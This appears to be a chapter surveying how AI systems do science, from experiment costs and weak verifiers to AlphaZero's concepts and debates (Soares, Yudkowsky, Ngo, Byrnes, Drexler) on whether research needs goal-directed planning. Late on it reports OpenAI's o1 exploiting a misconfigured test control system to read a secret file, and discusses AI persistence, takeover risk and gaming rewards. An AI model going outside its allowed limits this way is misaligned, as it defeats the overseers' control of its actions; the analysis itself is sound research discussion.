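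AHOIS, a group of agents that runs an optical laboratory, is closer to Adam. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe asking it what their equipment could do besides imaging. The equipment sends laser light through an optical fibre that scrambles the light into speckles. AHOIS proposed using the speckles scattered back from an object to identify it without reconstructing a picture.

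Before AHOIS trained a program to read the speckles, a critic agent flagged the possibility that they carried no information beyond the total brightness. The agent that had proposed the idea then set three tests, which required the measurements to differ between objects, vary in many independent ways, and not be mostly saturated or near zero. The measurements passed, and the trained program went on to identify 77% of handwritten digits and 83% of pictures of clothing. These scores are modest, since simple programs recognise more than 90% of the same digits from ordinary images. But AHOIS found this use for the speckles itself, by reasoning about the physics before it ran the experiment. A human supervisor could veto unsafe actions and correct plans that the hardware couldn't carry out.

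Forethought saves little when most trials succeed anyway. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Paul Raccuglia and others, who trained a program on chemists' unpublished notebook records of failed attempts to make crystals. The program's choices for a new group of compounds succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. By the cost rule, that improvement saves only about 16% of the cost of one trial for each success. Similar records could save far more in a search where one attempt in a thousand works.

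### Clinical trials

Trials are especially expensive in medicine. In 2018 Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the main trials behind new US drug approvals had a median cost of $19 million each. In 2019 Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo reported median lengths of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the three phases of clinical trials, or about eight years in all. They estimated that only 13.8% of drug programmes that enter the first phase end in approval.

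At these prices, even fairly weak forethought saves money. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Suppose that testing a drug in people costs $100 million on average and one in ten succeeds. Raising the chance to 26% would be worth up to $615 million in avoided testing costs for each approved drug. Genetic evidence may not cause the whole difference, since researchers may also understand these diseases better in other ways.

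A failed drug trial may harm its participants, and a larger budget can't make up for that harm. Doctors therefore have reason to demand forethought before a trial even if trials become much cheaper. Because this reason comes from the risk to participants, it applies equally when an AI proposes the drug.

### Do slow experiments cap the gains from AI?

If AI speeds up only the thinking, the experiments soon take up most of the time. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a general version of this argument in 2017. They proposed that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. For a project whose steps have to follow one another, if AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

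1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

times as fast. Speeding up 90% of the work a thousandfold makes the project only 9.9 times as fast, and no speed-up of that 90% can take it past ten. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, finding it instantly makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that AI could slow science down. The number of papers has risen enormously while progress has held steady or even slowed, so they doubt that producing papers faster will help. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, agrees and adds that AI produces more hypotheses to test without making real-world experiments cheaper. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers that gives this worry some support. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated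 with a 4.6% narrowing of the range of topics studied. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the threefold difference doesn't measure AI's effect.

More hypotheses are a burden only if nobody can tell which ones to test first. The formula also assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose a project takes one year of thinking and nine years to run 90 experiments that must be done one after another. Making the thinking instantaneous saves a tenth of the time. If the thinking also reduces the 90 experiments to nine, the project takes less than a year. The cap on the speedup then depends on how many experiments are necessary.

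Good evidence shows that choosing experiments well helps, but there is much less evidence that machines choose them far better than expert humans. King's program cut experimental costs 100-fold compared with random choice but roughly matched people, and Raccuglia's program beat chemists' success rate by 11 percentage points. A tenfold reduction from what good scientists already manage therefore remains mostly speculative.

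Simulation has a stronger record, at least in one field. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. King notes that AlphaFold's database holds predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and for many purposes a biologist can use the prediction instead of doing the experiment. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that people had measured over decades, and few fields have such a collection. A simulation built from theory can be wrong where the theory is wrong. Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to train on simulations, but warn that the usual calculation for a new material gives only a proxy for its stability.

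Engineers can also design experiments that produce data faster. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported collecting at least ten times as much data from a self-driving laboratory by measuring chemical reactions continuously as they flowed through it, instead of waiting for each to finish. So Tan's claim is too strong for experiments that fit in a tube or a plate, but it remains largely true of clinical trials.

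### Weak verifiers and false successes

The cost rule assumes that researchers can recognise a success. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 candidates works, and that the verifier passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones. Among 10,000 candidates, it will pass about one good one and 100 bad ones, and among a million, about 100 good ones and 10,000 bad ones. About 1% of the passed candidates still work, but the list of announced discoveries is a hundred times as long. If researchers try the most promising candidates first, that percentage falls as they test more.

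Forethought here saves money and also makes the candidates that pass verification more likely to be real. If it raises the proportion of good candidates to 1 in 100, half of those that pass are real. So a researcher with a poor verifier has reason to think before testing, even when trials are free.

Choosing the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose an instrument with random errors measures materials that are all equally good. The best of ten will appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. The record keeps improving as more materials are tested, although none is better than any other. Measuring the winner again reveals the error, because its advantage disappears.

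Systematic errors are harder to notice than random ones, because repeating a trial gives the same wrong answer. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. It chose recipes for compounds that computers had predicted to be stable, mixed and heated the powders, and used X-rays to identify the products. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes and made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of them supposedly new.

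In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random, and such a disordered crystal can produce an X-ray pattern very similar to that of the predicted one. The automatic analysis often did not account for this possibility. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended its purpose but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

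The robots did make and heat the powders, and the A-Lab remains an achievement in automation. Its weak point was the verifier, so more recipes would only have produced more of the same mistakes. The false successes were detectable because they shared a cause, which outsiders found by asking what else could explain the X-ray patterns.

Medicine has had the same trouble with quick verifiers. It takes years to see whether a heart drug prevents deaths, so doctors once relied on whether it suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they could measure quickly. Encainide and flecainide both passed that test. But in a large trial in the late 1980s, 63 of the 755 heart attack survivors who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A machine that tested a million compounds against the quick measure would have found many more drugs like these two.

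A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 10,000 candidates, an independent check that also passes 1% of bad ones would cut the 100 false successes to one, and a third such check would probably remove that one. Repeating the first check might remove none of the 100.

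## How far AI discoveries are independent of human ones

Jedlička (2026) observes in *Quo Vadis?* that many AI research systems closely mirror processes that only human scientists used to carry out, particularly when several agents take different roles and share the work. This likeness may be inherited, because people designed the teams and the models behind them learned from human writing. It therefore does not show that research needs specialists and shared labour.

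When an AI system shares a feature with human scientists, how strongly this suggests that science requires the feature depends on how likely the system would be to have it anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature, such as breaking problems into parts, is required. If it is, every successful system must have it. If it isn't, suppose that a system that learned without human examples would still have a 20% chance of having it, and a system trained on human writing a 90% chance. Finding the feature in the self-taught system raises the probability that it is required from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. Finding it in the system trained on human writing raises the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. Ten systems trained on human writing are hardly better evidence than one, because they were all trained on much the same text.

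This discount doesn't apply when a successful system lacks the feature. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman use such cases to argue that abilities often thought necessary for discovery, such as competence in the field and awareness of one's own limits, are common in human discovery but not necessary for discovery in general. One of their examples is a rule that FunSearch found for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item where it fits most tightly, whereas FunSearch's rule avoids leaving small, useless gaps. FunSearch found this rule without general competence in mathematics.

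The argument is good, but FunSearch is a weaker example than it seems. Its language model learned from code written by competent programmers, so its discoveries may have relied on human competence that the model picked up before the search began. A better test would use a system that never learned from human examples.

### AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo programs, which played the board game Go, began by learning from human games. Their 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

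After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This result is hard to interpret because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, two of the design improvements each added about 600 Elo points.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, though it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the other network could only imitate people and could not improve by playing.

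AlphaGo Master used the same training method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also used features of the position that people had chosen. AlphaGo Zero, by then a larger network with 40 days of training, beat it by 89 games to 11. Human games were evidently unnecessary for playing at this level. It is less clear whether they did any harm, because Master also kept some older methods of evaluating positions.

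AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, including how groups of stones survive, the value of the initiative, and several corner sequences that professionals play. It later dropped some of these sequences for variations that nobody had known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders (chases across the board in which one player repeatedly threatens the same stones), but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

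Since the program and the professionals had no teacher in common, the rediscoveries are good evidence that this knowledge comes from the game, though the order in which it is learned seems to depend on the learner.

Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's knowledge that people don't have. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had also learned by playing itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to overlook the danger to a ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts could learn to beat KataGo the same way. A player can therefore be superhuman against ordinary opponents without recognizing this danger, but not against opponents who look for such gaps. Whether this knowledge is required depends on which opponents the player has to beat.

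### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program might choose a move that humans also play, but for a different reason. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore looked inside the chess version of AlphaZero, which also learned only from self-play. They took positions from human games and calculated the value of a human concept in each, such as whether one side could capture the opponent's queen. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce that value. For many concepts, the sum was accurate after training but not before it.

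In the study's 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from the number of pieces on each side. The best weights settled close to the values that beginners learn (about five pawns for a rook and nine for a queen), which nobody had given AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It shows only a correlation, so the network may represent something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. It can also find only concepts that people already have. As AlphaZero got stronger, its treatment of threats at first became more like that of the chess program Stockfish, but later became less like it.

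*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. Strong play may involve moving beyond human concepts, or the deeper layers may store the same concepts in a form that such tests can't read.

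AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess. White has 20 possible first moves. In recorded games from before 1800, players nearly always pushed the king's pawn two squares, so their choices had only 0.33 bits of variety. By the end of the twentieth century, this had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, with all 20 moves equally likely, and narrowed its choices to around 3 bits. The early players' narrow repertoire was therefore not a stage that every learner has to go through.

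McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, two of the runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability of nearly 90% or more. The replies are about equally good. Someone who had seen only one run could easily have thought that good chess required that run's reply, and historians of human science face a similar risk because they have only one history to study.

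### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched the network's activations for patterns that were stronger throughout the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position than in lines its search had rejected. They kept a pattern only if it appeared to contain information missing from human games and examples of it helped another program to learn.

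In one chess position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen and regrouped its pieces on the other side of the board. This gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with so few players, practice could explain some of the improvement.

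If the result holds up, the champions were always able to learn these ideas, but neither they nor centuries of earlier players had found them. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues suggest that people's priors, goals, and limited time and computing power all contributed. Long agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that their way is the only one. But the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the researchers selected concepts that looked teachable.

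### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps until search and learning, general methods that make better use of growing computing power, overtake those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the same is true of science, copying human researchers is at best a temporary help.

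The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had moved their knowledge elsewhere rather than removing it. Engineers, for example, design vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. AlphaGo Zero also fits this description. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", which is true of human strategy, but people still gave it the rules, a scoring system, a network shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important.

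Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that human knowledge matters most when data are scarce. KataGo is evidence for a version of this even in Go, where data are unlimited. In 2019 its creator, David Wu, reported that it needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable self-taught programs. General improvements accounted for much of the reduction, but Go-specific aids added to it. Knowledge that a learner could do without may still be well worth having if each trial takes a lot of resources.

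AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, or about 19 a second. Adam, a robot that experiments on yeast, would need more than 13 years to run that many experiments at a thousand a day. AlphaGo Zero could play so fast because it knew the rules perfectly and could simulate the result of any move. Biologists can't do this because they are still trying to find out the rules of the cell. A game also has a fixed goal and a clear winner, whereas Lavoisier had to keep changing his question.

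Mathematics is the science most like a game, because a proof checker can enforce its rules. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described Minimo, a program that starts with only the axioms of a subject, makes up its own conjectures and learns to prove them. It improved at both tasks in logic, arithmetic and group theory, so a machine can learn some mathematics without human proofs. But its theorems were elementary, and a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

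Language models only partly fit Sutton's argument, because they use enormous amounts of computation, as he recommends, but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. So far, the most famous mathematical discoveries by AI have come from models that first learned from human writing and then improved through practice. Sutton's argument is well supported in games, but it is still a prediction about science.

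### Models trained only on old texts

A language model can't learn without text, but its developers can leave out everything written after a certain date. Demis Hassabis has suggested giving a model only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Several models of this kind now exist. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 isn't a reliable substitute, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Talkie's makers also avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages of old books, because these tools can insert present-day facts into the text.

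*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably included text from after that date. The tests also measure how hard it is for the models to predict descriptions of each event. For the historical models, the difficulty begins to rise around the cutoff and is higher overall for later events, as expected if the cutoff keeps out most later text.

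A clean training cutoff makes it possible to measure discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) counts how often models exactly recover results that appeared after their cutoffs, and relates that count to the *monofact rate*, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The monofact rate comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals, and 150 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 15%. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already used the same reasoning to explain why language models make things up.

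In two families of models, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries. This suggests that a model's ability to go beyond its training text depends partly on the make-up of that text. The monofact rate's connection with invented facts also suggests that the same data may help a model state both new truths and new falsehoods, so the model would need a verifier to tell them apart.

However, exact recovery is a biased measure of discovery. A model gets credit for finding what people found but no credit for finding a true result that nobody has reached, so the measure favours models that think like people.

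A historical cutoff also removes only the answers, since the books and journals of 1911 are full of physicists' analogies, arguments and standards of proof. If a model trained on them arrived at general relativity, the result would show that discovering the theory doesn't require having read it, but not that it can be discovered without physicists' methods. In mathematics, language models have already shown that they don't need to read the answer first, since there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to read. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because Talkie had less text to learn from than GPT-3 had in 2020 and might fail just because it is too small.

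### Steering machines away from the crowd

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans proposed a different way to make AI less dependent on human researchers, by predicting what people are likely to think of and looking elsewhere. In a 2023 paper, they built a network that linked scientists to the materials and properties in their papers. A program then took random walks through the network. A walk might go from thermoelectricity, the conversion of heat into electricity, to a scientist who had studied it, and then to a material that the same scientist had studied. If walks from a property often reached a material, someone was probably well placed to connect the two.

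Predictions of future discoveries improved by up to 400% when they took account of the scientists as well as the content of papers. What people discover next therefore depends heavily on who happens to know what, and not just on which ideas are promising. This is good evidence of the human limit that left Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease unnoticed.

Sourati and Evans then reversed the preference and looked for materials that seemed promising from the literature but were far from any suitable expert. People discovered these later, if at all. In an earlier version of the work, they checked the suggestions against calculations from physical theory. Materials farther from experts were no less likely to have the desired property, and were sometimes more likely to have it.

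The calculations are a weaker test than making the materials and measuring them. The program also used human papers to judge what was promising, so its suggestions still depended on what scientists knew, though not on where their attention was. Still, a developer could use a similar penalty to push some copies of a model away from the ideas the copies all favour.

### Experiments that worked before anyone understood them

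Mario Krenn's programs had no human experiments to imitate. The first, Melvin, which he and colleagues in Vienna described in 2016, put together virtual experiments from standard optical parts such as mirrors and crystals. It calculated what each arrangement would do and kept those that produced the quantum state the physicists wanted. In 2018 the Vienna group reported building one of its designs, which entangled three photons in a more complex way than anyone had managed before. (Entangled particles give results that are linked more closely than ordinary physics allows.)

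Krenn and Champion write that it usually took weeks to understand why a design from Krenn's programs worked. In 2017, one design led to a new way of producing entanglement, which extended an arrangement physicists first tried in the early 1990s. Laboratories have built many experiments designed by these programs, so the evidence here is stronger than for Krenn's gravitational-wave detectors, which exist only as calculations.

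A search can find a good design before anyone understands it, as the detectors suggested. But Melvin depended on quantum theory to calculate what each arrangement would do, and the people who developed that theory understood a great deal. People had supplied Melvin with exact rules, as they had AlphaGo Zero.

Besides satisfying curiosity, understanding can save calculation. Krenn and Champion use the philosopher Henk de Regt's definition, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they can see what their theory implies about it without doing the exact calculations. Krenn's later program Theseus draws each experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part, so that physicists can usually see at once how it works. After Theseus solved one problem about entangling two-state particles, physicists recognised the structure of the solution and extended it to particles with more states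 without a new search. This kind of understanding would be useful to a machine too, because it saves calculation as a simple model does.

### Which features have independent support

Learned guidance has the strongest independent support. AlphaGo Zero's makers built it to combine recognition with search, so its use of both is weak evidence. How much it learned to recognise without human help is better evidence. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion in 2015. That program had learned from human games and used search. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. An expert's intuition evidently doesn't have to come from other experts, at least when practice is easy to get and the rules are exact.

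The evidence that machines benefit from critics, specialised roles and written records comes almost entirely from language models, which are trained on human writing. Experiments that add or remove one of these features partly control for this, because the training data stay the same. But a model may respond well to criticism because its training data included thousands of peer reviews, so an experiment showing that criticism helps that model doesn't establish that every researcher needs it.

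The problem test provides a separate argument for records and checks. Such an argument is harder to find for drawing analogies between distant fields or having good taste in problems, and the machines that seem to do these things have learned from people who did them. When Claude helped carry Stepanov's method over to the Riemann hypothesis, it may have been doing something the problem requires of anyone, or something it had learned from generations of mathematicians.

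## Whether AI science needs goal-directed planning

An AI could also have learned the habit of persisting towards a goal from human writing. Some people expect this persistence in any AI that does difficult research, whatever it has read, because long projects fail without it. Others think that AI can produce discoveries even if only people have the goals. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which covers several things that human scientists do at once.

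### Three things called having a goal

Andrew Wiles was goal-directed in three ways while proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He had a *standard of success*, because a finished argument would either prove the theorem or not. He did *planning within the problem*, aiming first at a statement about elliptic curves that Ken Ribet had shown would imply the theorem, and then at smaller results that would lead to that statement. He also did *planning over the world*, which means choosing actions for their effects outside the problem, such as securing money, time or influence. According to Simon Singh's 1997 book on the theorem, Wiles worked in secret for years and published some finished research a little at a time so that colleagues would think he was still working on that research.

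Every searcher needs a standard of success, since without one it has no reason to keep one candidate over another. The standard can be loose. Lenat's program AM had only rules for judging what was interesting, and Lavoisier kept changing his question. *Artificial intelligence for science* suggests that scientists in cases like Lavoisier's have a constant aim, which is to find theories that account for more data. They turn this aim into a definite problem by deciding which phenomena a theory should cover and which constraints it must satisfy. They revisit both decisions when a theory contradicts itself or turns out to explain more than they expected. The standard can also be external to the searcher, as with FunSearch's separate verifier.

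Planning within the problem passes the problem test when the problem is long and its parts can be checked separately. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, so there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Given the right halfway statement, a searcher can look for each half separately, which leaves 20 billion sequences to search. Given the right statement after every five steps, it has only 400,000. The reduction is the same for a machine as for a person.

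The planning may not involve an explicit search through options, though. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat that fails to catch a mouse. Small adjustments happen all over its brain, and next time it acts on them without necessarily searching through any options. The chess network similarly plays at grandmaster level without search because Stockfish did the searching beforehand.

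Human scientists plan over the world mostly because of human limits. Wiles, for example, had one career, a salary and potential rivals. Any research project needs resources, but someone other than the researcher can secure them. Experiments are the difficult case, because an experiment is an action in the world that someone chooses for its effects. The robot Adam predicted what adding a nutrient would do to yeast, but it didn't need to predict what its funders would do. Experimental science therefore requires planning over some part of the world, though how large a part is disputed.

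### Does hard research require steering?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the hardest problems require a large amount of goal-directed planning. Under the behavioural definition in the book's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, whether or not the AI feels anything.

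If Anyone Builds It is less sure how hard a problem must be before it requires goal-directed planning. It considers two medical problems harder than Alzheimer's: cancer and ageing. It says cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of large areas of biology, but that it is hard to be sure. It expects with some confidence that the AI would have to be dogged and strategic only in the case of ageing. So a cure for Alzheimer's from a system with no persistence of its own would not refute its argument.

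Soares gave the reasoning in a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A long project in a complicated world keeps running into surprises. A system that switches to a new target after each surprise won't reach its original one, so a system that does reach it must keep returning to it. Soares finds this almost tautological. He adds, with less argument, that the target a trained system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers intended. His evidence is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control.

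The almost tautological part is true of a whole project, but a project can include people. Someone could ask a language model how to reach a result, try the answer, then describe what went wrong and ask again. The model needs no target of its own, because the person keeps returning to the target. Jarred Sumner did something like this when he asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis again. The human record fits this reading at least as well as Soares's, since it includes tenacious institutions as well as tenacious individuals, and an institution can persist while its members come and go.

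Soares could answer that developers will automate the requests, because waiting for a person to respond to every setback slows the work. That seems right, and developers have largely done this already. But if a few lines of code repeat the request, the persistence is in those lines, where anyone can read it and switch it off. Persistence is worrying when training has also put it into the model.

In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 on a computer security exercise that required it to break into a server and read a secret file, but the server failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that the test's own control system was misconfigured, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the file. If Anyone Builds It stresses that o1 was trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack. The incident shows that a model planning how to solve a problem can go outside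 the limits people had in mind. It is much weaker evidence that a model will seek money or influence, because o1 was still doing the exercise and stopped once it had the answer.

In his review of Soares's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts the link between long projects and persistence but doesn't think disaster has to follow. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and care about that more than the project when the two conflict. It might persist with the project without resisting the people in charge. Or people could decline to build systems that work alone on long projects.

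### The Ngo and Yudkowsky exchange

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from human history. Ngo pointed out that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science. Our ancestors had to survive and compete with one another, so people are better adapted to seeking power than to doing science. An AI trained on science could be better at science than at seeking power. He thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than to running a company, which takes motivation, long-term memory and consistency over years.

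Yudkowsky replied that people do mathematics with the same reasoning they use to chip handaxes and deal with other humans, and that mathematicians pursue goals all the time when they prove one result on the way to another. He compared these abilities to driving cars of different colours, and said that an AI that has only driven red cars will be very good at driving a blue one if anything points it in that direction.

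Both arguments are about what accompanies scientific ability, and humans, as a single species, are poor evidence for either. Ngo noted that people who don't know how two abilities work tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any mind that could see to also hear.

They disagreed less about mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a system could prove theorems far beyond human ability without being much of an agent, using a search procedure built around learned patterns. He said science was harder because people have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and look for experiments that would distinguish between them. He conceded that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be less dangerous than one that experimented.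 He also described a middle case, an AI that reasons about cause and effect only in one preprogrammed domain. Adam, which fits that description fairly well, already existed and had made modest discoveries.

Ngo then proposed a planner that writes plans only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and might be somewhat safer, but said the same system would become dangerous, without any internal change, as soon as someone described the real world to it. By this point they were arguing about whether an AI can have the ability to plan in the real world without a tendency to use it, rather than whether research takes planning. Examples of human scientists can't settle this question, because people always have both the ability and the tendency.

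In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky struggled to find a test on which their predictions differed. Ngo suggested a language model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read, with no ability to do science. He also had little faith in peer review, so well-reviewed papers would not have impressed him. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are much better evidence of scientific ability than a debate, but they don't settle the disagreement, because both men had allowed that mathematics might come first. The models that produced the proofs also write software and direct teams of other agents, as Yudkowsky's comparison with cars would predict. In Ngo's favor, the models didn't need to plan over the world to produce the proofs.

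### Invention without a library

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a more ambitious argument from human history. An AI that invents a new scientific paradigm can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who already know what to do, or it uses *consequentialism*, which amounts to wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. AI systems that learn by trial and reward work in this second way.

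Humans invented language, science and industry with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors, and he argues that imitation can't explain this because they had nobody to imitate. To see whether language models could do the same, he imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He predicts that today's models would make no progress. They would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. Only selecting ideas by their consequences would work indefinitely, and over the centuries that process would replace whatever the models had learned from people.

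A commenter on the essay objects that humans in the box would make progress, so models that failed to do so would be imitating humans badly. The commenter also wonders whether people who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal if they took obsessive notes. Byrnes answers that models imitate what a person knows today, or would know after a month of study, but not the process by which the person gets from one to the other. In the discussion of another essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, someone suggests a workaround in which a model would learn new material from its context, use it to write more training data, and train a new model on that data. This would store the new ideas, but the method would still need a way to reject the bad ones.

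Byrnes is probably right that open-ended discovery needs trial and some kind of reward. But what he calls consequentialism includes both planning over the world and much more limited processes. AlphaGo Zero learned by trial and reward, but its reward depended only on the game, and Minimo's depended only on formal mathematics. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless planners to play chess and design chips. If the models in the box kept the ideas that correctly predicted the results of their experiments, their standard of success would be based on consequences, but those consequences would be instrument readings. Human scientists also had to eat, but we can't tell from the human record whether science needed that.

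The models that produced the mathematics of 2026 had centuries of human mathematics to learn from, so their results don't test the box. But the results do weaken Byrnes's claim, made in February of that year, that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. He had also allowed that someone might get language models past human knowledge by adding the power of consequentialism. Models that learned from human writing and then improved through practice on mathematics look like a limited version of that.

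### Dividing up the planning

Eric Drexler drew a different lesson from human research in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Research and engineering already consist of many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, running simulations and checking results. Drexler argued that AI could do each of these as a bounded service, which does a definite job with limited time and computation and then stops. He argued that together these services could match or exceed anything a single agent could do, including research on better AI, without any of them having a long-term goal. He thought people expect AI systems to be unified agents with their own drives partly because evolved minds are the only intelligent things they have known.

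Laboratories and companies show that divided research can work, though the people doing each part have goals. The best reply to Drexler is that the hardest part of a project may be noticing that someone has divided it up wrongly. For example, a better service for weighing solids would not have led chemists before Lavoisier to weigh the air as well. Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents did worse than single agents when each step depended on the ones before. But Drexler's services don't have to share a project equally. One could spend an hour reviewing the whole plan, propose a new division, and then stop, as the other services do when they finish their tasks.

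In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argue for keeping people in control of an AI system's reasoning. Developers can reward a system for its results, however it gets them, or they can break the work into steps that people understand and judge each step. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could not launch thousands of telescopes and keep the design that worked, so they relied on a careful plan and on parts they understood. Long-range forecasts and theoretical research are similar, because the results arrive too late to learn from. A system rewarded for sound steps also has less reason to game the measure of its success than one rewarded for results.

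Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this idea in 2023. They trained two models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, one on human ratings of each step and the other on whether the final answer was right. When each model picked the best of 1,860 attempted solutions for each problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time and the other 72.4%. But in 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its reasoning model R1 mainly by rewarding correct answers. It had tried rewarding steps and given up, partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one was right.

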